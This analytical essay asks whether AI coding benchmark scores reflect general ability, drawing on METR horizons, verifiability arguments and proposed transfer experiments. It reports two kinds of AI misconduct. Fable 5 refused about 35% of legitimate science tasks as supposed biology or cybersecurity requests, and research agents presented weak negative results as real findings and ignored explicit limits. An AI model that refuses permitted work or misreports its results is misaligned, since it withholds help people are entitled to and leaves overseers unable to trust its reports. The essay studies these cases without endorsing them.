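METR found that the best models had horizons (the length of task they could handle) of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and contest math, and that these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were growing at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling only about every 20 months.

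The similar growth rates fit Burnham's "deep" and "contingent" worlds equally well, so the gap in level is more informative. The models of early 2025 could do nearly two hours of programming but only a few minutes of desktop use. A person who can program at that level can certainly use a desktop for longer than that. What the models had learned from code wasn't enough to make them competent at using a desktop.

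Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused much of that gap. METR cites a finding by OSWorld's creators that such clicks were responsible for 75% of the failures they examined. A model might plan a desktop task well and still fail because it clicks a few pixels away from the button. In that case, the model would have general ability but couldn't use it on these tasks until developers fixed the clicking. METR doubted that this was the full explanation, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read web pages as text.

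These figures are out of date. METR estimated that desktop skills were about two years behind the other fields, but models have since come close to the maximum score on OSWorld-Verified. No equally broad comparison has replaced METR's 2025 work. METR's regular measurements mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in September 2026 its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still relied on the 2025 work for other fields. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

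### Controlling a robot

In RoboDojo, a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images, a skill that seems even further from programming. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, and Astra scored 29.8%.

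In its announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that the other frontier models ran in the same harness and that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically for robots. The company adds that the model has improved even at robotics tasks on which it has "never explicitly been trained". If so, this is some kind of transfer. However, Anthropic may have trained the model on other robotics tasks, and it is unclear from the statement whether the RoboDojo tasks were among the untrained ones.

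Better coding probably doesn't explain most of this improvement. Astra and Fable 5.2 had similar scores on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2 (65.5% and 69.9%), yet Fable 5.2 did more than twice as well with the robot. Better vision is a more plausible explanation, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas where the new models improved.

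### How the leaders compare across fields

The same launch coverage includes scores for three leading models in other fields. The first column combines Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Its science score is from Mythos, and its other scores are from Fable.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Claude 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
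| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research at a command line | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| RoboDojo | Controlling a robot | 64.9% | 29.8% | – |

The models rank in the same order on the science benchmark as on the coding benchmark, which is not very surprising because the science tasks also involve working at a command line. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks last on coding but first on business workflows. Its 2.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 could be due to chance, but it leads Astra by 12.5 points. A company that used coding scores to choose between Astra and Gemini for office work would probably have picked the wrong one.

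Other comparisons show similar reversals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 66.4% to 57.9%, while Astra has the highest score that ARC Prize has reported on ARC-AGI-3. That doesn't prove Astra is better than every Claude model at unfamiliar games, because, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5.

Models with equal coding scores can differ widely on other tasks, which suggests that coding scores don't measure general ability well. In July, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index with 67 points each, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But Opus 5 beat all other models on two tests of office work and one of reasoning about images, and it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to Sol's 7.8%.

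Part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap may come from the harness, since Sol did about three times as well on the public games once it could retain its reasoning. Opus 5 may have gained from better memory too. Strands Agents reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its own open-source harness, though ARC Prize hasn't verified the figure. Because the harness can affect either model's score so much, the official gap shows that Opus 5 did better with the Standard harness, but it may be much weaker evidence of which model is better at learning a new game.

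Safeguards also distort some rankings, particularly for Anthropic's strongest models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It treated science questions as requests about biology or cybersecurity and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Artificial Analysis' run of Humanity's Last Exam, refusals and switches to another model affected 9% of the questions, and Fable 5 scored 53%, compared with 57.8% in Anthropic's figures. Those refusals matter to a customer who needs help with biology, but they aren't evidence of whether skill at coding carries over to science.

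## Whether the gap is between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work

Comparing models field by field gives mixed results. Training on office tasks has improved a model's coding, but the best coding model isn't always the best at business workflows. Some researchers instead divide work by whether its results are easy or hard to check.

Programming also includes both easy-to-check and hard-to-check work. A model that rewrites an old program can run both versions and compare their output. But there is no quick test of whether a model has organized code so that other people can extend it next year.

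Coding benchmarks mostly cover the parts of programming that are easy to check. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used AI agents in JetBrains' programming tools, and studied the one-third in which the user sent at least three messages. The engineers asked questions about their code, planned changes, and reviewed and reorganized existing code, often switching between these in one session. Benchmark tasks built from bug reports cover a much narrower range of work, and tests can't show whether a plan was sensible. So a model could be excellent at the tested part of programming but mediocre at the rest.

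### Greenblatt's three classes of task

Ryan Greenblatt described this view in detail in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering). He had seen models complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided that the results were easy and cheap to check and the work needed few new ideas. He guessed that the 50% time horizon for such projects was between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's task set. He had expected it to be about four times longer.

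Greenblatt's explanation is that the model can work in a loop. It writes tests, works on the program, runs the tests, fixes whatever failed and repeats the process. A bad decision does little damage because a later round of testing exposes it. He finds that in other kinds of work, models make poor decisions and have trouble noticing them.

Checkability therefore helps twice. Developers can train a model on the task, because an automatic check can supply the reward, and the model can use a check to correct its own work while doing it. Greenblatt sorts tasks into three classes accordingly (the examples are not his):

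1. **Software tasks that the model can easily check itself.** It rewrites a program and compares the output with the original's.
2. **Tasks that the developer can check but the model can't.** It predicts a company's sales in some past quarter. The developer knows the true figure and can reward a good prediction, but the model can't test its answer before submitting it.
3. **Tasks that are harder for anyone to check.** It recommends which of five research projects to fund.

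Greenblatt thinks performance drops most between tasks the model can check itself and tasks only the developer can check. The further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller to him.

He treats the need for ideas as separate from ease of checking, and his own trials show why. On two very large software projects, a model working almost alone did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. He also had it work on improving an AI system that was already well optimized. The results were again easy to check, but the model made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. It mostly made small adjustments and was bad at finding good ideas.

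Greenblatt doesn't disclose what the projects were, and he ranks the gaps by impression rather than measurement. But other evidence supports his claim about large, easy-to-check projects. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

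Even so, Opus 4.7 solved only 56% of the MirrorCode tasks, and no model could recreate any of the largest programs. An exact standard of correctness is evidently not enough when the program is big. The programs are open source, so the models may have seen them in training, although early tests suggested that memorization wasn't the main reason for the results.

### Training rewards or self-checking

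Greenblatt doesn't say which of the two advantages matters more, but his ranking suggests that a model's ability to check its own work during the task matters more than training rewards. Developers can reward a model both for rewriting a program correctly and for predicting past sales. If training rewards explained most of the success at coding, models should be about equally good at both tasks and much worse at choosing research projects. In Greenblatt's experience, the largest drop comes as soon as the model can't check its own work, even when the developer still can.

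A model that can check its own work could complete many more long tasks without being any more skilled at each step. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, it completes the task 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If it can test each step and retry once after a failure, it gets each step right 99% of the time and completes the task 82% of the time. A second retry would raise this to 98%. These figures assume that the test catches every mistake and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, so real gains would be smaller.

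If the gap is between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work, a high coding score partly reflects how easily programmers can find mistakes in code. The same model might then be good at reconciling a firm's accounts, where the totals have to match, even without having trained on accounts, but poor at the parts of programming that have no such check.

The large gap could still come from training. Tasks that a model can check easily are also easy for developers to train on, so developers have probably used far more of them. A model may also have to learn to check its work. Surge AI's model, for example, ran formal tests on coding tasks far more often after training on office work. If training teaches self-checking, the advantage of more training is hard to separate from the advantage of being able to check work.

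### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

METR has twice compared automatic tests with human review of the same code. In its *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had each taken the projects' developers 20 minutes to four hours. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a 95% margin of error of 19 percentage points.

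METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and found that none was ready to merge into the project. They estimated that even the four attempts that passed the tests would take a person an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The table shows how many attempts had each kind of problem.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
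| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The row for formatting and type errors counts against the inference about self-checking. Programs called linters and type checkers find most of these errors in seconds, so they are among the easiest for a model to check, while documentation is much harder to check automatically. If having a check available were enough to prevent errors, the model should have made far fewer formatting and type errors than documentation errors, but the two were nearly as common.

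The models that wrote emulators for Mechanize had a perfect emulator to compare theirs with, but they also failed to make full use of it. Training could well explain this, if it rewarded models for passing tests and seldom for tidy formatting or for testing every part of a program.

But fifteen attempts by one early-2025 model in a basic harness are thin evidence, and the two projects have unusually strict standards.

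METR (2026) later ran a larger comparison. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers can disagree about whether code is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% rate became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. The projects would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

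Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. OpenAI's audits showed that the benchmark's tests can be faulty, but complaints about style would remain no matter how good the tests were.

The results show that even within a single task, models do better by an automatic standard than by a human one. They don't show whether training or self-checking is responsible, because either could explain the gap. The models had no quick way to find out what a maintainer would think of their code, and a developer couldn't easily turn a maintainer's opinion into a training reward.

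Each model in METR's comparison submitted its work once, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise. METR doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the comparison came out in 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

### Requests that users had struggled with

More recent results come from Co-Design Bench, which researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities released in October 2026. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that they searched 37,463 requests from 26,314 real coding sessions for cases in which the user had rephrased a request, kept adding instructions or undone the AI's changes by hand. Experts turned these cases into 273 tasks and wrote 2,331 criteria that the models couldn't see. The researchers' system graded the results by trying out each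 changed application in a browser and inspecting the code.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten models. It met 69.9% of the criteria on average but completed only 26.4% of the tasks in full. Claude Opus 5 met 66.1% and completed 18.3%, while Grok 4.6 came last with 51.1% and 6.6%.

The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble, so these figures don't mean Astra fails three quarters of ordinary coding requests. menow.fr's *Créer une application avec l’IA* also points out that each request stayed fixed from the start, so the user couldn't correct the model along the way.

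The tasks average about 8.5 criteria each. If Astra had a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would complete only about 5% of the tasks. It completed five times as many, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. Astra seems to handle some requests completely and to misunderstand or mishandle others, which is a bigger problem than scattered small oversights.

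A model could check many of these criteria itself by opening the application and using it, but it would first have to work out what they are. If a user asks for a change to the price on an order form, for example, the model has to recognize that the total needs checking too. So a model's ability to check its own work depends partly on how well it understands what the user wants, which is closer to general ability than to skill with tests.

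Astra completed 41% of the benchmark tasks that asked for limited edits, some of them based on images, recordings or documents, but only 17.9% of those that required coordinated changes across a whole codebase. This gap doesn't fit a simple division between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work, because checking whether an edit matches a picture is not obviously easier than checking whether an application still works. The number of parts that had to change together probably mattered more.

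### Research by agents

Research is harder to check with tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The model had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on using the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

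The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small handmade or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex ended much the same way.

The agents had a useful check on their work, which is further evidence that self-checking is not the whole explanation. Kirgis and colleagues had instructed them to send drafts to AI reviewers. Through dozens of revisions, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly added caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction.

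When software fails a test, the fix is often small, and the model can find out within seconds whether it worked. An objection that the data can't support the conclusion may require a different experiment, which takes an idea as well as a day of work. So checks seem to help most when the model can improve its work in small steps, which is consistent with Greenblatt's decision to treat the need for ideas separately.

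The agents also had faults that had little to do with how hard the work was to check. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and ignored explicit limits on the paper's length. An agent can count pages and read its own budget, so it isn't clear that better checks would have helped. The agents may have picked up these habits from training on shorter tasks.

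Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the low scores leave little doubt about the verdict on these two papers.

Coding agents do better when an older program can supply the right answers. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, reported by OpenAI and academic partners. In one, agents rebuilt STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic sequence to their places in a genome. The team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 yeast sequences, and their results agreed more than 99.8% of the time. Across the eight projects, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct. People had to spend more of their time checking it.

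### Success rates inside AI companies

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do at work, because their makers choose tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI, he infers that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

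OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration* on November 18, 2026. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, in October agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Based on the curve that METR fits to its own results, these rates imply that agents complete half of all tasks that take a little over two hours. The same rough calculation puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter of an hour, close to Naam's figure of 16 minutes. Requiring 80% reliability makes the horizon look very short because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer.

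Part of Naam's 33-fold gap is also unrelated to how easily work can be checked. METR's task lengths are based on generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the area might work up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the company's systems, the gap could shrink to about threefold. That would fit Greenblatt's estimate that horizons on typical tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, although he was estimating 50% horizons. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch's general index, not measured directly.

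Success rates for different kinds of work are a better test of whether checkability matters. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *Research acceleration* also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models, which the Russian news site iXBT gives in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

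The low rate for building environments fits the view that checkability matters, since Greenblatt lists environments among the things that are hard to verify. But agents did slightly worse on code for running models, which should be easier to check because an engineer can measure its speed and compare its output with an older version's. They did much better at answering technical questions, although an agent may have no quick way to confirm an answer. Task difficulty could explain this pattern better than checkability does. Monitoring a training run may often mean reading a few charts, whereas code that serves a large model has to work with many other systems.

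OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The models have improved more than the rise since March suggests if researchers now hand over harder work, but less if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

Agents can also be valuable without being reliable, as long as people check their work. Naam reports that METR estimated that Anthropic's own index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but Naam cites two economists who found that increased spending could explain much of it.

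### Progress that pass/fail scores hide

Models may be improving at hard-to-check work even if the results don't show it. An employer who throws away every report below a certain standard won't notice when the reports improve from terrible to almost acceptable.

One researcher illustrated this by asking 12 OpenAI models to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. The models were released over about three years and ranged from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit a picture shows, and one of them argues for a wrong answer. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge trained to recognize digits from only six pixels. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements for a correct version, which the researcher had written, each attempt met.

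Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, when most succeeded, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which built the digit recognizer correctly and got other parts wrong. Attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but failed because of small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying program help its opponent. Grading only whole attempts would have made the ability seem to appear suddenly.

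The researcher also argues that the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, because early attempts were so bad that a grader would have had almost nothing to reward. Once models could do parts of the task, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. If so, whether a task counts as hard to check depends partly on how good the models are, and developers may be able to train models on work that now seems impossible to train on.

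This example is weaker evidence about original research. The experiment already had a published answer, so the researcher could list what a correct version needed, which nobody can do for an unanswered question. The example is also a single task, chosen to illustrate the point.

Near misses are common on some newer benchmarks too. In *BlenderWorld* (2026), which has models build 3D scenes from real-world references, GPT-6 Astra passed 94 of 223 tasks (42%) by meeting every criterion, and missed just one criterion on another 64 (29%).

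Near misses explain less of the gap in METR's comparison with maintainers, where many of the rejected patches evidently needed more than minor fixes. Even when METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

The pass/fail results leave out some signs of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that the maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

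Some OpenAI researchers also say that AI has begun to contribute to research ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), pre-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. These accounts are the recollections of a few employees of the company that sells Codex. Other researchers there complained that agents still lack research taste.

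## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The table compares the predictions of three explanations for high coding benchmark scores: general ability, intensive training on tasks very close to the benchmarks, and real ability that developers built one domain at a time.

| Observation | General ability | Drilling | Domain by domain | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models score highly on published coding benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
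| Published scores in many fields rise together over the years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Developers spend heavily on training tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Models do about as well on unfamiliar kinds of software project as on the benchmarks | Yes | No | Yes | Whether drilling explains the scores |
| Training only on code improves work in unrelated fields | Yes | No | Hardly | Whether the ability is general |
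| Coding scores predict scores in fields that no developer has targeted | Yes | No | No | Whether the ability is general |
| Better coders learn an invented task from fewer examples | Yes | No | No | Whether the ability is general |
| A neglected field keeps improving while developers work on others | Yes | No | No | Whether the ability is general |

Much of the public evidence belongs in the first three rows. The other rows are more useful, but results will rarely be a clear yes or no, so a good experiment has to measure how much ability carries over.

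### Training copies of one model differently

The most direct experiment starts from a single checkpoint and varies only the training that follows. It needs a non-code field for comparison, such as reviewing contracts.

1. The developer picks a checkpoint that already follows instructions, so that a change in answer format doesn't look like a change in ability.
2. It makes three copies. It trains one on coding tasks and one on contract tasks, using equal computing power, and leaves the third alone.
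3. Evaluators test all three on newly written coding tasks, newly written contract tasks, and a field that neither copy practiced, such as planning events.
4. The developer repeats the training with different random seeds, because a single run can be lucky.

People outside the training team should write the test tasks. In Surge AI's office experiment, the score on the company's own tasks held back from training rose by 17.5 points, while scores on five outside benchmarks rose by 2.8 to 9.6 points. Mehta and colleagues point out that the held-back tasks share tools and grading conventions with the training tasks. They also did not let the outside scores influence the reward, the training settings or the decision to stop training.

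The main result is a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = non-code gain from code training / gain from training on that non-code field directly

Suppose the untrained copy solves 40% of the contract tasks, the code-trained copy 43% and the contract-trained copy 52%. The gains are 3 and 12 points, a ratio of 0.25. Training on code therefore improved contract review a quarter as much as training on contracts with the same amount of computing power.

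A ratio near 1 would support general ability, and a ratio near 0 would support the domain-by-domain view. At 0.25, a developer who wanted better contract review should still buy contract tasks, but one who had already spent ten times as much on code might have gained a good deal of contract skill from it.

The event-planning test shows whether improvement depends on training on code in particular. If the code-trained and contract-trained copies of the model both gain 3 points on the test, practice at long tasks of any kind is probably enough to produce that gain.

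In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this experiment. They used the same recipe to train copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 100 games, 100 math problems or 100 coding problems. They then tested each copy on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of logic, math and puzzle tasks.

| Training | Reasoning Gym score | Gain |
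|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | – |
| Code | 59.0% | 2.9 points |
| Math | 62.3% | 6.3 points |
| Games | 63.5% | 7.4 points |

Training on code helped, but less than half as much as training on math or games. The copy trained on games may have had an advantage, since Reasoning Gym also includes games. We can't calculate a transfer ratio because no copy was trained directly on Reasoning Gym. The experiment also used only a hundred coding problems, far fewer than a frontier developer would use.

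The main weakness of this design is that every available checkpoint has already been trained on a lot of code. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared how training in different fields changes a model's parameters. The changes from math and from code did little for the other fields and often worked against them. The paper's explanation is that pre-training had already taught the models most of what they could learn from math and code. If so, a low ratio might only mean that the model had gained the benefits of code earlier. Repeating the experiment from a checkpoint with less code in its pre-training would help test this explanation.

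Training in other fields may improve coding more than training on code improves other skills. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other fields considerably improved math, code and science scores, while logic, simulation and table-reading improved mainly with their own training.

### Ceilings, scales and noise

A transfer ratio can be too high when the test is too easy. Suppose the untrained copy already solves 85% of the contract tasks, the code-trained copy 88% and the contract-trained copy 97%. The ratio is 0.25, because code training adds 3 points and contract training adds 12. But the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain, so the 12 points may understate how much contract training helped.

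One remedy is to use odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports training effects as odds ratios as well as percentage points. In this example, code training raises the logarithm of the odds by 0.26 and contract training by 1.74, so the ratio of the first gain to the second falls to 0.15. In the earlier example, where scores were near the middle of the scale, the ratio stays at about 0.25.

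The transfer ratio compares two gains on the same test, so it avoids comparing a point on one test with a point on another. But it depends heavily on the field. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small base model on each of four fields separately, and the model's score on the math test MATH500 rose by about 20 points each time. The ratio for math would therefore be close to 1, probably because any training brought out math that the model already knew. The model's logic and puzzle scores responded mostly to logic and puzzle training. An average over fields would hide this difference, so evaluators should report a ratio for each field.

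The transfer ratio can be low even for tasks that seem closely related. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a tiny chess model on games without any checks. They then gave it practice at escaping checks by a knight, which a player can't block. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability it gave to legal moves fell from 0.39 to 0.35. Practice at blocking instead raised that probability from 0.39 to 0.89, so the transfer ratio was −0.04/0.50, or −0.08.

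Noise can hide the gain from code. With 500 contract tasks, the standard error of the difference between two copies is about 3 points, as large as that gain in the first example. With 5,000 tasks it falls to about 1 point, but the ratio could still be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.4. Comparing the copies task by task narrows the range somewhat. If direct training barely improves the score, the ratio is useless, because dividing by a small and uncertain number can give almost any result.

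### Predicting scores on private tests

The second experiment tests whether coding scores predict how well models will do in fields that developers have ignored. Many people could run it, because it requires only testing frontier models, not retraining them, which few people can do.

1. Experts in several obscure fields write tasks and keep them private. The fields might include cataloguing a museum's pressed plants or settling disputes over shared grazing land.
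2. Before any model takes the tests, the researchers publish a predicted score for each model, based on its coding score, and say how large an error would count as a failure.
3. They also publish a rival prediction that uses only the model's release date and its size, or its price if the size is secret. According to Kearns, the dominant factor in benchmark scores appears to be a stand-in for model size, so coding scores have to predict better than size does.
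4. They test every model in the same harness and publish the results for every field.

The last step guards against selective reporting. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, made predictions of a similar kind from public scores. Using 34 models from 10 companies, he fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the science test GPQA Diamond from its score on SWE-bench Verified:

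GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, so Amin's formula predicts that it would score 87.9% on GPQA Diamond. Its actual score was 91.3%. Amin finalized the formula in March 2026, and the scores of five models released afterward all fell within its 95% prediction interval.

That success is less impressive than it sounds, because the interval extends 16.2 points in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.6 it runs from about 72% to 104%, past the maximum possible score of 100%. Amin's figures imply that knowing a model's coding score cuts the typical error from about 12 points to 8. Most of the scores came from the developers themselves, who have had good reason to train for GPQA.

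Amin also left out one company at a time and predicted its models' scores from the other companies' scores. The average error ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic, whose models were the most tilted toward coding. Anthropic's models scored an average of 6.9 points lower on science than the main formula predicted from their coding scores. These results are mild evidence that a developer can raise coding scores without raising science scores to match.

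Other researchers have used scores on many benchmarks to predict missing ones. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) hid half of each agent's scores on 54 benchmark measures and predicted them from the rest with a typical error of 6.3 points. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two dimensions captured most of the pattern in a table of scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Its method was unreliable for models whose strengths didn't resemble those of any other model in the table, and a model drilled on code alone might well be one of these. Developers also know these benchmarks and may have trained for many of them, so accurate predictions don't show that the ability is general.

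Burnham points out that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. This is the main weakness of private tests. For example, a data vendor could have sold a thousand plant-cataloguing tasks to every leading AI company, even though such tasks may seem obscure.

If coding scores predict the plant scores well, either general ability or hidden training could be the reason. If the models that code best score no higher than the others, that would count against the general-ability view, and hidden training couldn't easily explain it. Testing ten fields instead of one would make it less likely that developers had trained their models on all of them.

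### Teaching models an invented task

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of not knowing what a model was trained on by inventing the task. They might write the customs rules of an imaginary country, then give each model the rules with 0, 2, 8 or 32 worked examples and test it on new shipments. They would measure how many examples each model needs to reach, say, 80% accuracy. If coding strength reflects general ability, models that score higher on coding benchmarks should need fewer examples than others released in the same six months.

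*CL-bench* (2026) is close to this design, although it mostly measures how well models learn from documents, not from a growing number of examples. Its 500 contexts contain knowledge that models can't have learned in pre-training. According to *From Context to Skills* (2026), the tasks include applying an unfamiliar system of rules, following a new procedure and working out patterns from data. When the benchmark appeared, the highest-scoring model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks.

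That score is low partly because a model must meet every criterion to solve a task, and tasks have about 17 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 24% of the tasks. A score for partial success would be more useful for telling the explanations apart. GPT-5.1 also served as the grader, though it agreed with human graders more than 90% of the time.

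Marosi and Antal studied how quickly models learn a missing skill through further training. They trained chess models that read games containing checks but got no feedback on the replies to those checks. When they restored the feedback, the most advanced of these models learned to escape check with less than 1% of the training text that a new model needed. The figure was 3.1% to 7.5% when they included the steps needed to restart training.

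The models might have become quick at learning anything, so Marosi and Antal added a control. They scrambled the move names in a fixed way, which made a rule just as hard for a new model to learn. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so a good part of their speed came from knowing chess. An experiment on coding needs the same kind of control, because a model that learns customs rules quickly may be drawing on what it knows about real customs.

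Marosi and Antal also found that models learned a missing skill faster as they improved at everything else in their training data. They saw this with a 7-billion-parameter model too, after removing most of the text about the programming language Rust from its training. A model's score on the missing skill before the feedback returned barely predicted how fast it would learn. Among models with near-zero progress on the skill, that score correctly predicted which of two would learn faster only 53% of the time, while a measure based on their general progress did so 85% of the time.

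These results suggest a position between the two main views, in which each skill needs its own data but a better model needs less of it. However, escaping check is part of chess and Rust is one of many programming languages, so the experiments don't show that progress in code reduces the data needed to learn law.

The main weakness of invented tasks is that people have to build them from familiar parts. Customs rules resemble a computer program, with conditions, exceptions and definitions, so practice at coding could help with them without helping with negotiation. Some of the tasks should therefore have no formal rules. For example, a model could learn an imaginary magazine editor's taste in stories from the editor's past decisions.

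Few leading models come out in any six months, so researchers would also have to compare models within each generation and then combine the results, which would take years.

### Publishing results for each stage of training

Developers could make much of this guesswork unnecessary by publishing two things:

- scores on one fixed set of benchmarks, including some unrelated to code, before and after every stage of post-training;
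- the share of computing power that each stage spent on code.

If a model's contract-review score rose during a stage of training on code, that would be evidence of transfer, but a rise only after the developer added contract tasks would favor the view that models improve domain by domain.

Several open-model reports from 2026 publish part of this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives scores for two models after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and each of two further stages. It also reports that reinforcement learning shortened the larger model's average reply from 367 to 253 tokens, and that the next stage lengthened it to 495. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares scores on the same 35 benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. The score on MATH, a set of math problems, rose from 48.7% to 84.8%, partly because the model more often gave an answer that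 the grader could read.

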